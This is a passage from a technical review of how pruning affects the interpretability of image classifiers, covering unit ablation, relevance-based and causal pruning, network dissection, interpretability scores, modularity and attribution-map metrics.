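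The image patches show what activates the filter, and the deletions show which decisions depend on it. When both suggest that the filter detects curves, that description is more convincing than with either kind of evidence alone. Abbasi-Asl and Yu show this agreement for three filters, which they chose from among the most important in the layer, so it is unclear how often the two agree.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% and 25% of the filters from individual layers of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. Some classes lost much more accuracy than the average, while others improved.

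### The dispute over class-selective units

A unit that responds to only one class is easy to describe, and it is tempting to assume that such units do most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption by deletion. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} ,$$

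where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on its favourite class and 0.1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.8. A value of 1 means that it responds to one class only.

They then set each channel's output to zero in turn and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so deleting the more selective channels tended to do less harm. This relationship came almost entirely from the early layers and was absent in later ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deleting selective channels was no more harmful than deleting others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095.

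Morcos and colleagues conclude that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading. They acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, although they found similar results with a measure that counts this information. They also acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features such as edges or wheels, which most descriptions of units refer to.

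Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is a poor measure of the damage. They deleted single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

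The two results are consistent because an average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to a net loss of 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Deleting another unit, which responded to waterfalls, caused a 50-point loss in the waterfall class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when deleted alone.

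Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much its deletion lowers overall accuracy. Deleting units with low selectivity tended to lower average accuracy slightly more, but the loss for the worst-affected class grew with the selectivity of the deleted unit. The sum of a filter's absolute weights predicted both kinds of loss, which may help explain why Li and colleagues' pruning rule works.

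With 365 classes, the largest drop in accuracy will partly reflect chance, so Zhou and colleagues deleted random directions for comparison, each of which mixes the outputs of many units. This reduced the accuracy of the worst-affected class less than deleting a unit did. They also deleted units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced the accuracy of a given class. Five deletions lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and ten lowered it by more than 40, while random sequences of deletions made almost no difference.

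They could also predict, to some extent, which class would be most affected by deleting a unit. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on the units of two others. The classifier used how closely each unit's active regions matched human-labelled concepts. It predicted the worst-affected class correctly for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. This is much broader evidence for describing units by deleting them than Abbasi-Asl and Yu's three examples.

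A channel can be important even if removing it does little harm on average. Network slimming trains on a loss summed over all images, so a bed detector that helps mainly in two of 365 classes has only a limited effect on that sum. Whether slimming keeps the detector depends on how much it reduces the loss on those images compared with the penalty on its γ.

Batch normalization also affects how much we can learn from deleting channels. Morcos and colleagues found that it lowered the class selectivity of individual channels and made networks more resistant to losing many of them. Zhou and colleagues found that it also reduced the class-specific damage from deleting a single unit. Because slimming requires batch normalization, the networks it prunes may have fewer channels with a clear role for one class.

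### Whether networks need selective units

Deleting a filter shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether a network needs such a filter to learn the task. One trained AlexNet can need its bed detector to recognize bedrooms even if another network could learn to recognize them without one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection to earlier work on both sides of the debate over whether selective units matter. It adds that deleting one unit at a time can be misleading when units are redundant, and cites tests in which deleting several at once suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

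Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains, they added a loss term that discouraged class selectivity, then checked whether the network still learned to classify. They found that networks do not need to learn class-selective units, and that learning them sometimes impairs performance.

However, a later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), found that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), while discouraging it made them more robust to natural disturbances.

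Zhou and colleagues' results still hold for the networks they tested. Someone who wants to explain why a particular network recognizes bedrooms has good reason to examine its bed unit. But that unit's importance is weak evidence that any network for the task must contain one.

### Pruning by relevance

Testing every filter by deletion is slow, so some researchers estimate each filter's contribution from an attribution method instead. Yeom and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and divides the score for one class among the units below it, layer by layer. In the version they chose, unit $i$ receives

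$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j .$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$ in the next layer, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives inputs of 3, 1 and −2. The units that sent the first two get relevance 0.75 and 0.25, and the third gets none. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A filter's score is the relevance summed over all positions of its channel, then averaged over some reference images.

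In their main tests, Yeom and colleagues removed 5% of the filters at a time and fine-tuned after each step. On Scene 15, a set of photographs in 15 categories, the unpruned ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88.28%. With 55% of the filters removed, accuracy was 85.38% when they ranked filters by relevance and 80.17% when they ranked them by weight size. Pruning by relevance saved only slightly more computation than pruning by weight size, and two gradient-based scores saved more than either. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the filters removed, all four scores gave accuracies between 93.05% and 93.42%.

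The differences were much larger without fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues restricted networks trained on ImageNet to three random classes and scored the filters using ten images per class. At some pruning levels, pruning by relevance beat pruning by weight size by 27 points on VGG-16 and 48 points on ResNet-18. Fine-tuning makes much of the difference between scores hard to see, as it did in the tests of scaling factors.

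Yet even without fine-tuning, two scores can preserve accuracy while keeping quite different units. Yeom and colleagues showed this with small networks that classify points on a plane. They removed 1,000 of each network's 3,000 hidden neurons, and pruning by either relevance or weight size preserved the learned boundaries well. But the first 250 neurons that each score would remove overlapped by 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% on the three tasks. Two random sets of 250 would overlap by about 8.3%.

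This makes it hard to treat the neurons left after one pruning run as the features that matter. The networks were very large for such simple tasks, so they probably contained many interchangeable neurons. Two different sets of neurons could then each be sufficient for a task without either being necessary.

### What good pruning shows about relevance scores

In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) use pruning to test the relevance scores. If a score correctly identifies channels that contribute little, removing them should do little harm. This is similar to the masking tests used on attribution maps, except that it removes channels inside the network instead of parts of the input.

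They tried many variants of relevance propagation, with different rules for different parts of a network, and selected those that best preserved accuracy under pruning. They again restricted the task to three ImageNet classes, used ten reference images per class and did not retrain the network. The table shows the largest share of components that could be removed with each method while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 3 points. "Pixel-tuned" refers to rules already known to give faithful attribution maps.

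| Network and components | Tuned for pruning | Pixel-tuned | Rule of Yeom and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26% | 23% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization, filters | 28% | 23% | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45% | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57% | 51% | 48% | 33% | 26% |
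| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66% | 51% | 44% | 39% | 47% |

The last two rows concern a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and uses attention heads to combine information from different patches. For these heads, Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal, and the rule of Yeom and colleagues did no better.

In the convolutional networks, rules that give faithful maps also identified removable filters, but a rule can prune well without giving faithful maps. The simple rule LRP-ε pruned these networks very well, although it tends to produce noisy maps. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that there is less noise in the middle of the network and that adding up scores over a whole channel cancels some of it. For the transformer, the rules known to give faithful maps were not the best for pruning. A score's success at pruning is therefore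 evidence about channels, and its map needs a separate test.

Pruning also mainly tests the lower end of the ranking. A method can correctly identify the 40% of filters that a network can spare and still rank the important ones in the wrong order. The researchers also chose the tuned rules based on how well they pruned, which may explain part of those rules' lead in the table.

Yeom and colleagues point out that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Before scoring a ResNet, they merged each batch normalization layer into the preceding convolution, which left the predictions unchanged but affected the relevance scores. Slimming's γ can also differ between networks that compute the same function.

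In versions of relevance propagation that allow negative values, a low score can also mean either that a channel has little effect on a class or that it counts against it. A channel for cat features, for example, may count against the class "corgi". Such a channel may still be needed to recognize another class, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues got the best results by first removing the channels with relevance closest to zero, rather than the most negative ones.

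### Causal effects and repeated measurement

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, return to direct intervention. They cut a unit's outgoing connections and compare the probability that the network gives to the correct class before and after. A unit here means a neuron, or a channel in a convolutional network. Its causal effect is the average relative change over $M$ images:

$$\xi_n = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \frac{\sigma^*_n(x) - \sigma(x)}{\sigma(x)} ,$$

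where $\sigma(x)$ is the original probability and $\sigma^*_n(x)$ is the probability without unit $n$. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, that image contributes −0.25. A negative average means that the unit helps.

The method then tests each class separately, using 128 images and a 5% significance level. A unit with no significant effect on any class is "neutral". If at least one class shows a significant effect, the unit is "critical" when its overall average is negative and "detrimental" when it is positive. C-SWAP works backwards from the last layer, removing neutral and detrimental units as it finds them, so each new measurement reflects the earlier removals. It removes critical units last, and only if the user wants a smaller network.

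Testing each class separately guards against the problem that Zhou and colleagues identified. When Bauvin and colleagues pooled the images of all classes into one test, the method classified too many units as neutral or detrimental, and the network lost important information. However, separate tests can make a unit with no effect appear significant. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm 40% of the time.

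The labels should also be read with some caution because they depend on relative changes in probability. Suppose removing a unit raises the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.03 in one image. That image contributes +2, which cancels out eight images whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The average effect is zero, even though the network still gets the first image wrong and has become less certain about the other eight. C-SWAP labelled 22% of the units in ResNet-18 detrimental, but removing any one of them would not necessarily improve accuracy.

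Bauvin and colleagues compared pruning methods by plotting accuracy against the share of parameters removed and measuring the area under the curve. A score of 100 would mean perfect accuracy at every level of pruning. They did not fine-tune the networks, and the ImageNet tests used ten classes.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | MobileNetV2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 |
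| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 65.6 | 18.2 | not available |
| Causal effect, measured once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 | 49.4 |

The full method did best on all three networks, and on ResNet-18 it removed up to half of the parameters without losing accuracy. But the causal score alone, measured once before pruning, did worse on ResNet-18 than relevance or Integrated Gradients. Much of the improvement must come from measuring the score again as pruning proceeds. Abbasi-Asl and Yu's greedy algorithm relies on the same principle, since a unit's importance depends on which other units remain.

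Repeated measurement is not enough by itself, however. The comparison included a method adapted from circuit discovery, which looks for the smallest part of a network that can perform a given task. This method also prunes progressively, but it scored 49.6 on ResNet-18 and only 24.6 on ResNet-50, where random pruning scored higher.

### Zeroing a channel and removing it

"Deletion" refers to several different operations in these experiments. Morcos and colleagues set a channel's output to zero. They also tried replacing the output with its average, which removes the same information but keeps the usual signal level. On CIFAR-10, using the average did more damage than zeroing, possibly because many channels are inactive on most images and strongly active on a few, which makes zero a more typical value for them than the average.

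Zhou and colleagues instead set a unit's weights and bias to zero. In a network without batch normalization this silences the unit. With batch normalization, a channel whose filter is all zeros still produces

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right).$$

If a filter's weights are set to zero, its channel can still produce a constant output after batch normalization. For μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and β = 0, the channel outputs 1 everywhere. Silencing it completely requires setting γ and β to zero too.

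In a residual network, removing a channel that a shortcut carries also removes the matching channels in other layers, so the experiment measures the loss of the whole group. Bauvin and colleagues say that relevance-based methods, which researchers first applied by masking neurons, do not capture these dependencies. This may be why relevance did worse than random pruning on ResNet-50 in their comparison, although it did far better than random in experiments by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues. The two studies also used different classes and measures, so the way channels were removed may not be the only reason their results differ.

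### Pruning for a few classes, and cues that should not count

Deleting a filter measures its importance only for the images tested. For example, a network may need a filter to recognize ambulances but not corgis. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that when ResNet-18 and VGG-16 had to recognize all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they could lose only a few percent of their parameters before accuracy fell noticeably. They could lose far more when they had to recognize only three classes.

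Pruning can isolate the part of a network that serves one task. In one example, a vision transformer's attention heads were pruned with the aim of preserving its recognition of two corgi breeds. For a test image of a corgi beside a cat, the cat's features disappeared from the attribution map before the corgi's did. Random pruning disturbed the corgi's mouth and ears in the map much earlier.

Such pruning keeps the channels that help produce the right answer, including any that detect cues unrelated to the object. Suppose most corgi photographs in a dataset carry the same watermark, and one channel detects it. Deleting that channel lowers accuracy on similar photographs, so CAR will rate it as important and C-SWAP may classify it as critical. Relevance propagation may also correctly give it a high score, because the network does use the watermark. Yeom and colleagues suggest checking attribution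 maps during pruning for such "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

To reveal the problem by deletion, researchers need images in which the cue doesn't predict the class, such as corgis without the watermark and other dogs with it. On such images the channel lowers accuracy, and its index can become negative. If the channel also detects something useful, removing it may do more harm than good. A milder option is to multiply its output by a number between 0 and 1, which in a batch-normalized network means shrinking γ and β by the same factor. The network stays the same size and depends less on the watermark, unless later layers are retrained and amplify the signal again.

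## Concepts and modules found inside pruned networks

A filter can be essential to a network without detecting anything a person could name. Deleting the filter shows which classes the network then classifies less accurately, but to learn what the filter detects, researchers have to compare its activity with the content of the images. The main study that does this for pruned networks used weight pruning, so its findings may not fully apply to channel pruning.

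### Counting concepts with network dissection

The comparison requires images in which people have already marked what appears and where. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several labelled photo collections into one, called Broden. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene and 234 parts of objects, along with some materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

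The method runs every Broden image through the network and records the activation of unit $k$ at every position. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these values exceed. For each image $x$, it enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. The last step compares this region with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that people labelled with concept $c$:

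$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 6,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The union has 14,000 pixels, so the ratio is about 0.14. The unit receives the label of the concept with the highest ratio, and counts as interpretable if that ratio exceeds a cutoff, which was 0.04 for Bau and colleagues and 0.05 in the later study of pruned networks.

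A cutoff of 0.05 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share just under a tenth of their area. It is still well above chance, because regions scattered at random would cover about 0.5% of a concept's pixels, giving an overlap of at most 0.005. The fixed threshold also makes some concepts impossible to detect. If a colour covers more than a tenth of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of them cannot reach an overlap of 0.05, even if it responds only to that colour.

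Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Among units that people could describe in the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has few concepts for simple patterns. A unit that detects something Broden lacks counts as uninterpretable, however clear its pattern is.

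An experiment on AlexNet shows why accuracy after pruning can't stand in for interpretability. Replacing the 256 units of the network's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units (a rotation) reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%. The mixtures still carry the same information and support the same predictions, because a later layer can undo the rotation exactly.

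Bau and colleagues also found that adding batch normalization to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of concepts, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its units during training. If so, the batch-normalized networks that slimming works on may have fewer nameable units even before pruning.

### Dissection after weight pruning

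*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) considers three ways pruning might affect interpretability. Pruning might make a network more interpretable by removing weights that obscure a simpler function. It might make the network less interpretable, because with fewer weights it has to represent several concepts in the same units. Or it might make no difference until accuracy starts to fall.

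They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training (the procedure of the lottery ticket hypothesis), and trained again. Eight rounds leave $0.8^8 = 16.8\%$ of the weights and ten leave 10.7%. The paper says they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the methods it cites remove the lowest.

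After each round they dissected the last group of layers, counting how many of its 2,048 units were interpretable and how many distinct concepts those units covered. The results were similar for all three networks. Both counts held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Accuracy also matched the original network's down to 16.8%, was about a percentage point lower at 10%, and then fell more steeply.

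Frankle and Bau conclude that removing the weights a network doesn't need for accuracy neither reduces nor improves its interpretability. This is evidence against the idea that a pruned network is easier to read because only the essentials remain. ResNet-50 was exactly as interpretable, as measured by dissection, after losing five sixths of its weights. But dissection compares single units with concepts and ignores connections. Someone tracing how a wheel detector uses the layer below would have fewer weights to follow in a pruned network, and the concept count would not reflect this.

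They also sorted the concepts by type for one of the three networks. Objects and scenes fluctuated more than simpler concepts as the network was pruned, and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning. A network's more abstract concepts may therefore be most at risk, though evidence from one network is weak.

The counts could have stayed level while the units being counted changed, so Frankle and Bau followed individual units. With 89% of the weights pruned, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network still were. About 70% of those had the same concept as before, so a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

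The 80% is hard to judge without knowing what share of all units was interpretable. If that share were also 80%, units that gained and lost their concepts at random would produce the same figure. Agreement on the concept itself is more impressive, because there are hundreds of possible concepts. It is also somewhat surprising, because the pruned networks had relearned almost everything from an early point in training. The early weights and the surviving connections apparently determine much of what a unit learns to detect. Retraining the full network from the same early weights, but with the images in a different order, would show how much of the change came from pruning, but Frankle and Bau do not report such a run.

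### Two conjectures about pruning filters

These networks all kept every channel, so they had as many channels as before that could match a concept. Frankle and Bau acknowledge this limit and offer two conjectures about what would happen if whole filters were removed. The network might become less interpretable because it has less room for intermediate representations. Alternatively, if the removed filters were never necessary, as Liu, Sun and colleagues argue, the number of interpretable units would stay the same and they would make up a larger share of the remaining units.

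If a layer has 100 units, 60 of them interpretable, and pruning removes 30 uninterpretable ones, the interpretable share rises from 60% to 86%. If pruning instead removes 30 units regardless of interpretability, about 42 of the remaining 70 would be interpretable, and the share would still be 60%. A rising share would be evidence that pruning tends to keep interpretable units, but only if it is measured before retraining, which can change what the remaining units detect. The number of distinct concepts also matters, because a layer could keep most of its interpretable units and still lose its only lamp detector.

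No later study seems to have dissected channel-pruned networks in this way. A study of concepts on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, extracts them by a different method. The closest evidence from network dissection comes from widening a layer. Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers. The new network matched many more distinct concepts, although its accuracy was half a point lower. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add a significant number of concepts.

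This suggests that narrowing a layer could remove concepts without reducing accuracy, which would favour the first conjecture. It also suggests that a very wide layer has surplus units. But the widths of these networks were set from the start, and their fully connected layers had also been removed, so the experiment is only a rough guide to pruning.

*Dirichlet Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2020), a channel-pruning study, displays the first-layer feature maps of small networks for a few example images and reports that the less important channels can be less clear. In LeNet, however, the digit was recognizable in almost all the maps, important or not. This is to be expected in a first layer, whose channels are lightly filtered copies of the input. The paper presents the maps as illustrations and leaves a more rigorous test to future work.

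### Scoring units without a list of concepts

Channel pruning has had one larger test, which used a measure that doesn't depend on labelled concepts. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) builds on a task that Borowski and colleagues designed for people. The person sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and have to say which one activates the unit strongly. People who usually get this right have presumably understood what the unit responds to.

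The automatic version replaces the person with a measure of how similar images look. As the preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, sets out, this gives a probability $p_i$ of choosing correctly in task $i$, and the unit's score is the average over $N$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

If a unit's strongly activating images all show striped fabric, a new striped image is easy to place and $p_i$ is close to 1. If the images have nothing visible in common, the choice is a guess and $p_i$ is about 0.5. MIS stands for Machine Interpretability Score, or Mechanistic Interpretability Score in the study of pruned networks.

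Zimmermann and colleagues checked the score against human responses from an earlier experiment, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected more than 130,000 of them. The score ranked the models in the same order as the human responses did. The earlier experiment also found that units active on fewer images were not noticeably easier to understand. This bears on the hope that sparse networks will be easier to interpret, but the finding concerns sparse activity, whereas pruning makes the weights sparse.

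### GoogLeNet under three kinds of pruning

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, applied the score to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They pruned it in three ways. The first removed weights, the second removed whole output channels, as slimming does, and the third removed channels only from a layer's input, much as slimming does in networks with shortcuts.

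The pruned networks classified well after 50 passes of retraining. GoogLeNet reached 72.3% accuracy with 60% of its parameters removed by pruning input channels, compared with 72.1% for the unpruned network after the same extra training.

The correlation between pruning rate and interpretability score was 0.092, so a linear relationship accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the scores. Von Rad and Seuffert conclude that there is no significant relationship. They nevertheless say in their introduction that pruned networks might become more interpretable, which this figure hardly supports. Frankle and Bau had also found that moderate pruning made no difference, but they measured something else and removed only weights, so the agreement is limited.

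The GoogLeNet result is weaker evidence about channel pruning than it may look. Von Rad and Seuffert give no separate correlation for output channels, so a rise under one kind of pruning could have cancelled a fall under another. Pruning can also change the average score without changing the score of any remaining unit. Suppose half of 100 units score 0.9 and half score 0.7, for an average of 0.80. Removing 30 of the lower-scoring units raises the average to 0.84, although the remaining units are no easier to understand. Comparing each surviving channel's score before and after pruning would avoid this averaging problem.

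More strikingly, some of the networks that they pruned and did not retrain still scored high with an accuracy of about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This is possible because the task tests whether a unit's activity is predictable from the look of an image, and the calculation uses neither the correct class nor the network's answer. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mainly distinguishes colours. Its unit for blue would be easy to understand, since all its top images would be blue, but the network could not tell a blue car from a blue bird.

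Damage from pruning might even push units in this direction. A unit that used to combine fur, ears and a certain pose may respond to brownness alone after losing most of its inputs. Its top images would then look more alike, and its score could rise even as the network loses its ability to recognize dogs. Von Rad and Seuffert did not examine individual units for this, so it remains a guess. Together with the rotation experiment, their result means that either accuracy or interpretability can be lost without the other. Bau and colleagues' rotation removed most of the concepts without changing the predictions, while Von Rad and Seuffert's pruned units still scored well after the network could no longer predict accurately.

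The scores in the output layer were also odd. Each unit there stands for one class, so the images that most activate the "tiger cat" unit should mostly show tiger cats and be easy to match, yet the scores were consistently low in all the networks. Von Rad and Seuffert checked whether units for well-recognized classes scored higher in three of the pruned networks, two of which had lost output channels. They found no significant correlation (all coefficients were below 0.09). One possible explanation is that the score relies on visual similarity, while photographs of the same class can differ a great deal in pose and background. If so, units with simple visual patterns score higher than units for abstract categories, and a pruned network could keep a high average by losing the abstract ones.

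### Modules in pruned networks

Even if single units are hard to interpret, larger groups of them might be easier. In 2020, Filan and colleagues looked for such groups in small fully connected networks that they had trained and weight-pruned. They treated each network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose connection strengths are the absolute values of the weights. A module is a group of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network.

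For a division of the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the standard measure is the normalized cut,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{W(X_i, \bar X_i) + 2\,W(X_i)} ,$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leaving group $X_i$ and $W(X_i)$ is the total strength of those inside it. The inside connections count twice because both of their ends lie in the group. Suppose two groups each have a total strength of 9 inside and share connections with a strength of 2. Each contributes $2/20$, for an n-cut of 0.2. If the same total strength were spread evenly, with 5 inside each group and 10 between them, the n-cut would be 1. A lower value means a more modular network. An algorithm called spectral clustering searches for a division that keeps it low.

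A low value means little on its own, since a search for groups will find some in any graph. Filan and colleagues therefore compared their trained networks with untrained ones and with random networks that had the same distribution of weights. The second comparison is essential after pruning, which sets most weights to zero, because a graph with few connections is easier to cut into groups even if the zeros are in random places. The trained networks were more modular than the untrained ones, and often more modular than the random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, made them much more modular.

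These baselines show that the arrangement of the weights is not random. To show that pruning produces the modules, one would also have to compare each network before and after pruning. In 2021 Filan and colleagues replaced the paper with a revised one, in which they call networks "clusterable" rather than modular and make their main claim about trained networks, without emphasizing pruning. They also added ways to encourage clusters during training, which reduced accuracy only slightly in fully connected networks.

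Strong connections within a group don't show that the group has its own function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this in ordinary networks, including convolutional ones with channels as nodes. It compared the members of each cluster within a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. One test deleted the whole group and measured the loss of accuracy. Another generated an image that activated the group as strongly as possible, on the assumption that neurons with related tasks should respond to the same image.

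Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster often was not. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, removing clusters based on the weights of the whole network did roughly 1.5 times as much damage as removing random groups. In a similar network on CIFAR-10, removing the typical cluster did about half as much damage as removing a random group, although a disproportionate number of clusters ranked among the most damaging. In most of the networks, one image could excite a cluster more strongly than it could a random group. However, the clusters did not specialize in particular classes, and by one measure they were less class-specific than random groups.

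Hod and colleagues recommend their tests to screen for groups worth studying, but acknowledge that a group can pass without being much use for understanding the network. In a later workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Casper, Hod and colleagues make a stronger claim, that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are often highly clusterable and locally specialized.

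Channel pruning may well affect modules differently from weight pruning. Weight pruning can cut the connections between two groups, whereas slimming keeps all connections between the remaining channels, so any separation has to come from weak weights. The graph that Hod and colleagues use accounts for scaling factors by multiplying a channel's incoming weights by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. Deleting a channel with a small γ therefore cuts few strong connections to the layer below. Its outgoing weights may still be large, in which case slimming could remove a channel that holds a module together.

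## Measuring attribution maps before and after pruning

Concept counts and modules describe the whole network, while an attribution map explains a single prediction. Doctors and engineers therefore usually consult a map to find out why the network gave a particular answer. Pruning might make these maps clearer by removing weights that assign slight importance to irrelevant pixels, but a pruned network might also produce a clear map for a wrong answer. Researchers compute scores over many images because a few examples can be picked to make a method look good. Most of the studies below removed individual weights. Two also removed channels or filters, and one of these used network slimming.

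### Concentration, mass and rank

Suppose an image has four pixels, and a map gives them scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. The first two pixels show the object and the other two show background.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, measures how concentrated the scores are. It sorts their absolute values from smallest to largest, $\phi_{(1)}, \dots, \phi_{(d)}$, and computes

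$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

where $\lVert\phi\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the absolute values. If every pixel has the same score, $G$ is 0. If one pixel has all the credit, $G$ is $1 - 1/d$, which is almost 1 for a real photograph but only 0.75 for four pixels. In the example,

$$G = 1 - 2\,(0.05 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.25 \times 0.375 + 0.6 \times 0.125) = 0.45 .$$

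*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines two other scores, which need a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask, here $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the image that lie inside the mask, where $k$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Here $k = 2$, and the two highest scores are 0.6 and 0.25. Only the 0.6 is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

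Swapping the 0.1 and the 0.25 raises the mass to 0.85 and the rank to 1. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.05 instead lowers the mass to 0.15 and the rank to 0. The Gini index stays at 0.45 in both cases because it doesn't depend on where the scores are.

None of these scores measures faithfulness. Suppose a network recognizes corgis by a watermark in the corner of the photograph. A faithful map assigns nearly all its attribution to the watermark, so it has a high Gini index and a mass close to zero. A map that highlights the dog scores well on mass and rank but is wrong about what the network uses. Mass also depends on the size of the object. If the object fills 40% of the image, a map with equal attribution everywhere has a mass of 0.4.

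### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Researchers test whether an attribution map is faithful by removing the pixels it ranks highest and checking whether the network gets worse. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call their version ROAD, for "remove and debias". It removes a growing share of these pixels from each test image and records the network's accuracy at each step. A steep fall in accuracy suggests that the network was using those pixels. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarizes the fall in a single number.

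The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. If the test paints them black, the shape of the hole can reveal the class, since a map that outlines a parachute perfectly leaves a parachute-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues express the problem with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a class $C$, a mask $M$ that marks the removed pixels, and the altered image $x'$,

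$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x') .$$

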